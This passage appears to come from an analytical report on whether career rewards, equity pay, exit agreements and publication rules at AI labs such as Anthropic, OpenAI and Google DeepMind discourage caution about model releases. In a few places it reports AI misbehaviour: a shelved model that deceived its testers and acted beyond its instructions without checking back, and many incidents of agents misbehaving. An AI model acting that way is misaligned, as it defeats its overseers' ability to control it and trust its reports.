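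Gemini 3.5 Pro seems to have been delayed mainly because it wasn't good enough at writing code. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) described coding as part of the hold-up, and three engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to make coding a priority. One of them said the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Six current or former employees also blamed low morale, the Taiwanese site ETtoday reported in *Gemini 3.5 Pro為何遲遲未登場？* (2026). Google denied this, saying that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and that more than 90 percent of people offered AI jobs had accepted.

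Google evidently chose to miss the launch date it had publicly promised rather than ship a disappointing model, so a launch date does not override everything else there. But customers would have noticed weak coding on the first day, whereas a missing safety test might never have come to their attention. An evaluator at DeepMind therefore couldn't safely conclude from this delay that managers would welcome a request for another month of risk assessment.

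On 5 August, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions, according to a Chinese summary, 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026). Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, took the promotion to mean that Google was putting execution first, as 李 reported in *Gemini 3.5 Pro延迟发布、人才持续流失*. This was an outsider's inference, and Google's own explanation was that Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy.

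Staff could have concluded instead that a missed deadline doesn't end a career at the top of DeepMind. According to 智东西, Kavukcuoglu had already overseen Gemini's development for more than a year, so Google promoted the person in charge of the late model. A missed deadline might do more damage to the careers of people lower down, who have less chance to explain what went wrong.

DeepMind's message about coding was much clearer. In the summer of 2026, anyone there who wanted processors, money or attention had a good reason to work on it. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to a failing project with a reorganisation and a reallocation of computing power, and that coding was now in "big focus" inside the lab. The same engineer said some employees had received large bonuses to stay.

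Another engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said people push themselves "because it is a race", which sounds more like competition between companies than hope of promotion. The engineer also thought constant crunch time usually doesn't work, because people burn out. Praise comes from colleagues as well as managers, and this engineer still admired Brin, the founder who had been urging everyone to speed up, for being "incredibly hands-on". The engineer complained of never having seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area, but Google replied that Hassabis was frequently in the London office.

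Google eventually skipped to its next generation. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu announced wider access two weeks later in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their AI agents had misbehaved. Mills (2026) suggested in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that this might make Google's extra time look less bad. A delay that was embarrassing at first could look prudent a few months later, which is a reason to be wary of judging a lab's caution by its release dates.

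### What happened to the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The work had earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, most of the original authors had moved to other work in the past year, and almost a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company. Some went to Gemini projects, others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Google's drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

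Jumper joined "Code Strike", a team that Google set up to catch up in coding, and then left for Anthropic, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). If a Nobel laureate ends up on a coding team, less famous scientists might well expect to as well. DeepMind's researchers, who also face stricter rules on what they may publish, could conclude that working on Gemini is now the surest way to gain standing. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science programme, came close to confirming a change of priorities when he said that DeepMind used to organise its research around single grand challenges and that "the strategy has evolved" towards Gemini-powered systems that help scientists.

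However, the AlphaFold team may have broken up simply because it had finished its work, which would fit many of the facts. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, quotes the computational biologist John Moult, who co-founded the competition that AlphaFold dominated. Moult found the break-up "not surprising", since DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, before the worst of the trouble with Gemini. Some of the moves were also to fusion and genomics, which are research fields rather than product launches.

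AlphaFold wasn't safety work, so the breakup of its team is evidence about how DeepMind treats long-term science, but only weak evidence about how it treats caution. Safety researchers may have noticed that a distinguished record didn't keep the team together when the lab's priorities changed, though whether they noticed or cared is a guess.

### How typical are these accounts?

French-Owen warned that there was "no single OpenAI experience". Some teams worked at full speed all the time, others monitored long training runs, and others kept a steady pace. He worked on products, where a launch is the natural measure of success. Someone on a safety team might have described quite different rewards.

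Nolan's report on DeepMind relies on four people, Axios's on six and Reuters's on seven. Most of them spoke anonymously, and the same person may have talked to more than one reporter. Unhappy people are also more likely to contact a journalist. Lynch and Yegge describe Google as it was years ago, and neither was writing about DeepMind. None of these accounts covers promotion at Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

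A contented former employee of OpenAI and two disgruntled former employees of Google, writing years apart, all describe employers that reward people for building and launching things. Lambert's advice is consistent with their accounts. This agreement is reasonable evidence that visible progress helps a career at these companies, as one would expect, since most technology companies want their engineers to produce things.

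There is much less evidence that caution harms a career. None of these people describes an evaluator who lost a promotion after asking for more time, or a manager who marked someone down for running an extra test. Lynch comes closest, but he complained that careful work went unrewarded, not that anyone punished it. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, though, a lack of reward can be enough to make people neglect caution.

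### Safety as a selling point

Caution can also raise a person's standing. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future powerful AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks Leike had a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, saw this as a sign that a lab's commitment to safety was starting to matter in the competition for researchers, alongside access to processors and pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million. Anthropic had benefited most from this change.

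Rival employers don't always judge candidates only by the models they have helped to ship. At least one wanted Leike, whose reputation rested on safety and who had just criticised an employer in public. A lab that recruits on its reputation for safety also has to give such people respectable jobs to keep that reputation. But Leike was one of the best-known safety researchers in the world, and a junior evaluator who criticised an employer in public might not attract the same interest.

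Public praise for safety researchers doesn't always bring them resources, either. OpenAI had presented its superalignment team as vital but never gave it the computing resources it had promised, according to earlier *Fortune* reporting that Lazzaro cites.

It has also become harder to tell why people choose the lab with a reputation for caution. When Jumper and two other AlphaFold researchers joined Anthropic in 2026, the company was ahead of Google in coding and preparing to sell shares to the public. DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of aggressive offers, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich from a stock market listing. Alex Turner more clearly left on principle, resigning from DeepMind's safety team in June over a contract with the Pentagon. ETtoday reported that Turner also thought DeepMind communicated less about safety, to its staff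 and to the public, than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

OpenAI gave its evaluators some encouragement in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, so it probably wasn't seeking publicity. Employees could see that a safety finding had stopped a flagship product and that the head of safety had explained the decision to the press. Promoting the people who found the fault would encourage evaluators more.

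## How does owning company shares affect an employee's judgement of risk?

AI labs pay their staff largely in shares, and investors in a fast-growing company tend to want new products. A late model release can therefore cost an employee money, even one who never expects another promotion.

### What Anthropic's employees own

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November at $83 a share. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that, according to an updated prospectus, the company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter, or $106,920 per person per month. *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (IT之家, 2026) puts the headcount at 5,300 and share-based pay at $1.1 billion of the total. That works out at about $69,000 a month in shares per employee, nearly twice the cost of salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes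 combined.

The average covers sales staff as well as senior researchers, so it doesn't describe anyone in particular. It is also an accounting cost, and companies generally record shares at their value on the day of the grant, so someone who joined when Anthropic was much smaller may own far more than the accounts suggest. But the workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at least four in five employees had worked there for less than two years.

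Before the listing, employees could sell only through tender offers. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning one at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). By November, the company's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

Employees still can't sell all their shares. On the first day of trading, current and former staff, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares in total, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Four more releases of 303 to 353 million shares each follow between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shares become available for sale just after the company publishes its results for 2026. These later releases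 include outside investors' shares. Many employees must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of what they own, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

Each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 of their shares in the offering itself for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Those sales account for all of the 23,648,646 shares that Anthropic (2026) reported existing shareholders had sold. The first public buyers paid $111.50 a share a few hours later. Within five days the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

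### OpenAI's share pay and the price of a researcher

Muppidi reports in *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI told investors its share-based pay had risen more than fivefold in a year, and that it signalled further increases for some employees after Meta recruited a group of its researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* later put OpenAI's average share-based pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee.

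OpenAI's staff have also had more chances to sell their shares than employees of most private companies. Mascarenhas's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* reports that they had sold nearly $3 billion of shares since 2021. In October 2025, they sold another $6.6 billion in a single tender offer.

New employees at OpenAI once had to work for a year before any of their equity vested. The company cut the wait to six months in 2025 and dropped it that December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI wanted newcomers to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. OpenAI presumably meant ambitious projects, but a newcomer with vested shares also has less to lose by objecting to a launch.

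Offers from rivals can be much larger than ordinary pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In September 2026, a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after one year, according to Kabir. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so the researcher probably gave up a large part of the money.

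Job offers from other labs make unvested shares less of a reason to stay. A researcher whom several labs want can ask the next employer to replace the shares they give up, but a risk evaluator with few outside offers has to accept the loss.

### What a three-month delay might cost

An employee who owns $3 million in shares would lose $300,000 if delaying a model by three months cut the share price by 10 percent. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spends on an average employee in three months.

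It's hard to know whether 10 percent is realistic. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, partly because some of its recent models had disappointed users. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4 percent on the news. He thought the fall was small because people already knew about the weaker models. A fall of 4 percent would cost the employee $120,000.

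Ordinary market movements can be larger than either figure. An employee whose shares were worth $3 million at Anthropic's first public trade would have had about $2.2 million five days later, even though no model had been delayed. An employee who sees swings of that size may stop thinking about how one launch would affect the price, or may become more anxious about anything that could lower it.

An employee's view of a delay also depends on when they can sell their shares. If the price falls in December and recovers by April, an employee who can't sell until spring loses nothing. A delay just before they can sell might cost them money, particularly if they have planned to buy a house. Anthropic's largest release of shares comes right after its annual results, so its staff have a reason to want good news around then. People who must hold their shares for years have less reason to worry about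 a short delay and more reason to worry about an accident.

A stock market listing also makes it harder for an evaluator to escape the problem by selling their shares. US law generally bars employees from trading on important information that the public doesn't have. An evaluator who finds a serious fault in an unreleased model may have to keep the shares until the fault becomes public.

The effect should be weaker at Google DeepMind. Google pays its staff partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, which also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing. A delay to a Gemini model would probably move Alphabet's share price less than a similar delay at Anthropic would move Anthropic's.

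### The people who make the release decision

A junior researcher has little influence over the share price. If a memo from the researcher in the example raised the chance of a delay from 50 to 52 percent, the expected cost to the researcher would be 2 percent of the $300,000 loss, or $6,000. Annoying a manager could easily cost more than that. An executive who can order the delay without anyone else's approval faces the full loss, and probably owns much more than $3 million in shares.

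Anthropic's co-founders held about $99 billion in shares at the last private price before the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). They say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, a portion Pollard valued at $112 billion at the offer price. That implies a total of $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion each. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million if they count only the fifth they mean to keep.

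These sums may not influence a founder in proportion to their size. Someone who has just received $280 million in cash can live comfortably whatever happens to the share price, while an engineer whose savings are all in shares might worry more about losing $30,000. Founders also care about control of the company, their reputation and their reason for starting it. The example shows who has the most money at stake, but not whose judgement it distorts most.

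Shares can also create pressure among colleagues. If all 5,300 employees owned $3 million each, a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost them nearly $1.6 billion in total. An evaluator who had persuaded the company to wait would know this, and so would their colleagues, most of whom wouldn't have seen the test results.

Anthropic has tried to keep some of the people who oversee it free from this financial interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board and that the company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The special voting shares that employees receive have no financial value, but many employees also own ordinary shares that do. The trust is also somewhat removed from everyday release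 decisions, in which the chief executive, a co-founder, plays a central part. Some reformers would go further and pay risk evaluators entirely in cash.

### Accidents and the limit on what shares can lose

Owning shares can also make an employee more cautious, because a serious accident would probably lower the shares' value. An employee who thinks a launch might ruin the company has a financial reason to stop it.

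Suppose a delay would reduce the value of an employee's shares by 10 percent but remove all risk of an accident, and the employee thinks only about the shares. If an accident would halve the share price, the delay pays off only when the chance of an accident is above 20 percent. If an accident would make the shares worthless, the chance must still be above 10 percent.

Owning shares gives an employee about the right incentive to wait when the company would bear the whole cost of an accident, as it might if faulty software drove away customers. The incentive is too weak when most of the harm falls on other people, because the share price can't go below zero. The table uses the example of a company worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe that would destroy it and cause $10 trillion of harm in total.

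| Chance of catastrophe if the lab launches now | Employee's expected loss from launching | Employee's loss from waiting | Expected harm to everyone from launching | Cost to the company of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $15,000 | $300,000 | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| 2% | $60,000 | $300,000 | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 15% | $450,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 trillion | $100 billion |

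With these numbers, society as a whole is better off waiting once the chance of catastrophe passes 1 percent, but the employee gains financially from launching until the chance reaches 10 percent. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the threshold for society would fall to 0.1 percent, while the employee's would stay at 10 percent.

The calculation shows only what the financial motive adds. Employees have more to lose than their shares, because a large enough catastrophe would harm them and their families, and most people would care about the strangers harmed as well.

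A large personal stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) that American banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis of 2008, and perhaps did worse. The executives generally kept their shares as the crisis approached and lost a great deal of money. They may have taken risks that looked good for shareholders at the time, or they may not have seen the danger. An AI executive who keeps billions of dollars in shares could be confident and wrong in the same way.

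### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on the governance of advanced AI. He left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. In May, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that people who refused could lose their vested equity, and that those who signed could not even mention that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. The *New York Times* later put the value of his vested shares at about $1.7 million. He said they made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth, and he expected to lose them all.

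The delay in the earlier example would have cost the employee a tenth of their holding, while OpenAI's terms put all of an employee's holding at risk. The terms also applied to vested shares, which employees normally regard as their own, and took effect when people were leaving and might have had the most to tell the public.

OpenAI changed course soon after Piper's report. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published documents bearing Altman's signature that gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling, and a private company's shares are worth little to someone excluded from every tender offer.

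Later in May, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement agreements unless the company had made the same promise in return. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. In June it said it would treat current and former employees alike in tender offers. Kokotajlo had been ready to lose his shares, but under the new policy he could keep them.

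His refusal is strong evidence of what he believed, because he expected it to cost him so much. It is weaker evidence of what everyone else believed. People who signed couldn't criticise the company or explain their silence, so outsiders can't count how many worried about safety and how many just wanted to move on. OpenAI says it never used its power to cancel shares, but the threat could have kept people quiet without being carried out. Whistleblower laws limit what such contracts can forbid, though a former employee may want to question a company's judgement without accusing it of breaking any law.

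### Jacob Coxon and the shares he never received

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher. Staff there must stay six months before any equity vests, so he received none, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. At the company's average rate, six months of share pay would have come to a little over $400,000, and a researcher's grant was probably larger.

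Coxon wrote in his resignation post that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He later told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably kept their vested shares.

Coxon warned about the whole AI industry, including OpenAI, his previous employer, in which he still owns equity. On the day of Anthropic's listing, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, as Nolan reported. A sceptic could argue that his equity means he gains if his warnings hurt Anthropic, but such a ban would hurt OpenAI as well, so a wish to raise the value of his shares probably doesn't explain his support for it.

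He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He thought fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes became excessive at Anthropic and helped people justify pressing on. Four months is a short time to spot cut corners, but this part of his account deserves some weight because it doesn't help his campaign.

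Coxon's resignation is good evidence that a person can give up shares over a belief about risk. It is weak evidence that shares had made his colleagues careless, because his explanation has more to do with competition and the belief that Anthropic must lead.

An employee whose shares have vested can usually leave and keep them, unless the contract has terms like OpenAI's old ones, which could let the company take them back. An employee whose shares haven't vested loses them by resigning or being fired. This gives even someone who doesn't want the next model launched early a reason to stay and avoid annoying their manager.

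### Selling shares, giving them away and leaving

Lab employees don't always behave as if money were their main concern. Anthropic staff sold fewer shares than they could have in the company's 2026 tender offer, and in October 2025 OpenAI staff sold about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion maximum the company had authorised. People who were desperate for cash would have sold more.

But employees who keep their shares still have a financial interest in the price, and some probably kept them because they expected it to rise. Anthropic's valuation did roughly triple between the plans for the tender offer and the listing, although each share gained somewhat less because the company had issued new ones in the meantime. Selling would have made an employee's wealth depend less on the next release. So low take-up of a tender offer is better evidence of confidence in the company than of indifference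 to money.

Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company matches employees' gifts of shares, in some cases with three shares for each one given. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) treats the cost as a notable expense for investors.

An employee who pledges shares to charity has less to lose personally but still has a reason to care about the share price. Suppose the employee with $3 million pledges half of it and the company donates three shares for each one pledged. The charities would expect $6 million. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the employee $150,000 and the charities $600,000. Someone who believes the money will save lives may want a high share price more than a selfish colleague does, and may feel better about wanting it.

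The founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their equity works in a similar way, except that it is "voluntary, revocable", according to the prospectus. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. As Canelakes points out, the value of all this giving depends on the share price.

Wealth can also make people more independent. A person with several million dollars in the bank can refuse an assignment, quit without another job lined up, or spend a year writing about what went wrong. Coxon could give up his Anthropic shares more easily if he expected to live on his OpenAI ones, though he hasn't said that this influenced him. Kokotajlo was willing to leave without his shares, but many people with a family and a mortgage would not have been.

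A grant of shares can discourage an employee from leaving for a few years, then make it easier to leave once the shares can be sold. At Anthropic, many employees will be able to sell most of their shares for the first time in spring 2027. If the shares have been keeping worried staff at the company, resignations over safety should rise after that. Some people will leave then simply because they can afford to, so their reasons for leaving will be better evidence of this effect than the number of resignations.

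## Does the wish for scientific credit make researchers hurry?

Many researchers at AI labs trained as scientists, and scientists build their careers on credit for discoveries. Under the priority rule, most of that credit goes to whoever publishes first. A team that reaches the same result a month later usually gets less, however carefully it worked. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus, and Charles Darwin was distraught when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript that closely resembled his own unpublished work on evolution.

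The rule encourages hard work. It also encourages openness, because scientists can only claim a discovery by telling people about it. But Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work", as Hill and Stein (2025) recount in *Race to the Bottom*.

### Racing to solve a protein

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested Darwin's complaint on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the work but gives a rival a better chance of publishing first. In the model, the projects that promise the most acclaim attract the most rivals, so scientists hurry most on the most important ones.

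Structural biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It records when they collected their data and scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data show. Hill and Stein used facts known before each project began, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the protein would earn. They used this prediction as their estimate of its potential. In a sample of about 16,000 structures, they compared proteins ranked near the top by potential with those near the bottom.

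Scientists working on a high-potential protein were over 60 percent more likely to be racing another team. They finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

When Hill and Stein allowed for the size and complexity of each protein, the gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth, which suggests that difficulty explains little of it. Lead scientists also did worse work on high-potential proteins than on their other proteins, so the gap doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose high-potential ones.

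Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to try to be first. Their structures were about as good as other scientists' for low-potential proteins and better for high-potential ones. From this comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition for credit cut more than four months from work on a high-potential protein and lowered the quality of the structure by 0.4 standard deviations.

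This is close to the comparison one would want for AI labs, because both kinds of scientist worked in the same field but under different rewards. The match is imperfect, since the genomics groups had bigger teams and solved somewhat simpler proteins. Caring less about credit evidently didn't slow them down. They deposited their structures about a year sooner on average, probably because they seldom stopped to write a paper.

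Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that they almost certainly had the problem to themselves expected to take 17. The first group planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but their score for care was only 3.4 percent lower. They probably expected to save most of the six months in other ways, perhaps by working longer hours or putting other projects aside.

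A larger version of the survey received 8,237 replies from scientists in several fields. Researchers in every field expected to finish sooner if they had a rival, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted replied, and people don't always do what they predict in a survey.

Other teams later redid many of the rushed structures and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. The first improvement took about three years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

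### What second place costs

Scientists who lose a race say they were "scooped." In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) identified 1,611 races in which separate teams each deposited the same structure before a competitor's version became public. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44 percent of the pair's total. Losing teams still published 85 percent of their projects.

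Scientists whose teams lost a race also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later papers, with a drop of 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. This fits Holmström's argument that reputation matters most early in a career. An established name also offers some protection. Well-known teams took 65 percent of the citations when they beat obscure teams, but obscure teams took only 46 percent when they beat well-known ones. A researcher at a famous AI lab may therefore lose less by coming second than someone at a small company.

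Scientists greatly overestimate the danger of being beaten to publication. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of this happening between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. They expected to lose 59 percent of their citations if they came second. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

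This mistake can cause a lot of unnecessary hurry. Suppose a paper would earn 80 citations if researchers published it now, and 90 if they spent three more months on checks and still came first. If coming second reduces citations by 21 percent, they should wait unless the chance of a rival publishing in those months is above 53 percent. If they believe the reduction is 59 percent, they will rush when the chance is above 19 percent. Accurate information about how second-place papers fare would then lead to more careful work, even if the rewards stayed the same.

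### From proteins to AI models

Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in fields where researchers can predict which projects will matter, finishing second carries a real penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work. AI research probably meets the first condition, since everyone can see the main benchmarks and open problems. The third is more doubtful, because a new training method may fail however long its inventor spends on it. Safety testing fits that condition better, because another week of testing will often reveal more faults.

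Safety researchers want credit too. The first team to show that a model deceives its testers will get more attention than the second, so both teams have a reason to publish before ruling out other explanations. Hurrying may lower the quality of the research, but an early warning can still be useful if others can check it.

A structural biologist usually decides when to submit a paper, while a researcher at an AI lab rarely decides when to release a model. The wish for credit can therefore explain rushed experiments at a lab more easily than a rushed launch. Mistakes in structural biology are also easier to fix, since a later team can redo a poor protein structure for about $120,000, while no one can undo the harm that a dangerous model has already caused.

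Structural biologists are also unusually secretive. Four in five of those surveyed by Hill and Stein said they rarely or never share findings before a journal publishes them, so they can't tell how close a rival is and may assume the rival is about to publish first. AI researchers used to be much more open, but their employers have been making them less so.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

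In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarised the report, researchers now needed several approvals and had to hold some papers back for six months. The delay applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

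ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers refused to release some papers, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad. DeepMind also held back research that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

One researcher told the *Financial Times* that a ban on publishing was "a career killer". DeepMind acknowledged the change in policy but said it still shared a lot of research. Google had been moving towards restricting publication for some time. In February 2023 its head of AI told staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted on Slashdot (2023).

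An embargo can increase or reduce the pressure to hurry. It gives rivals six more months to publish first, so an author who still hopes for priority has a reason to finish the research sooner and let the embargo begin. A researcher who never expects to publish no longer has to beat rivals and can take more time, unless the employer wants the result for a product.

### Did the rules drive researchers away?

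Zeki Data, a British data company, has tracked the job moves of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about two to one, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Of those who left in the most recent year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of such hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

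Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and the company's researchers say the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. Neither claim shows that the rules caused the decline. The ratio compares hires with departures, so it can fall just because a company hires more slowly. A lab that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it then hires only 20 and still loses 10, its ratio drops to 2 to 1.

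Comparisons with other companies are also difficult. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1 and OpenAI's was 5.7 to 1, but both were growing much faster than DeepMind and had fewer long-serving employees to lose. Meta's ratio was only 3 to 1. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes how several major labs lost prominent people in the same week in June 2026.

People were leaving DeepMind before the *Financial Times* published its report. Sifted had already found that researchers were leaving because the lab was turning towards products, and counted sixteen former employees who had started their own ventures within twelve months, up from seven. In June 2025, Fortune published figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that DeepMind engineers were almost 11 times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to DeepMind. Those figures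 came out only two months after news of the rules, so most of the moves had probably happened before that news. OpenAI's engineers were also eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

The kinds of people who left are slightly better evidence. DeepMind's embargo applied to generative AI, and the lab lost expertise in language models while gaining it in robotics and in machine learning for science. We would expect this pattern if the embargo drove people away, but rival labs also bid hardest for language-model researchers, which would have the same effect. A fairer test would compare departures from teams under the embargo with departures from other teams, before and after the change, and account for outside offers.

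The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on money, morale and Google's position in the AI race. But some people told the *Financial Times* that they had left directly because of the publishing restrictions, according to ITdaily. The rules probably led some researchers to leave DeepMind, but we can't tell how many from Zeki's figures. OpenAI would also have been an odd choice for researchers who left mainly to publish, since most safety work there went unpublished in 2025, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*.

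### Credit inside the company

Researchers who can't publish still want recognition for their work. Their colleagues and managers can see what they do, especially when it contributes to a model that ships. At DeepMind, the teams working on Gemini products also have more access to resources than the research teams. When researchers apply for other jobs, they can usually name the models they helped build without revealing how they did it.

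If a lab blocks publication, researchers who want scientific credit will probably seek some of it by working on a successful launch instead. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, that would raise the reward for visible progress even if the employer left pay and promotion unchanged. This is an inference that no one has tested at a lab, and some researchers may respond by caring less about credit of any kind.

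DeepMind's restrictions may also have hurt researchers who find faults more than those who build things. A researcher who improves Gemini can point to the product, but one who shows that Gemini is weaker than a competitor, or that a competitor's model is easy to misuse, may have only a paper. DeepMind reportedly held back such papers. Managers could still reward this research internally, but they would be rewarding work the company preferred to keep quiet.

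Evaluators outside the labs can face the same difficulty. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they worry about revealing trade secrets. Outside evaluators depend heavily on published work for their reputations, so they may agree to softer wording to publish at all.

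### Secrecy and the spread of capabilities

Keeping research secret can also slow the spread of powerful AI. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and other researchers at Google published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. If Google had kept the design secret, its competitors would probably have needed more time to build such systems.

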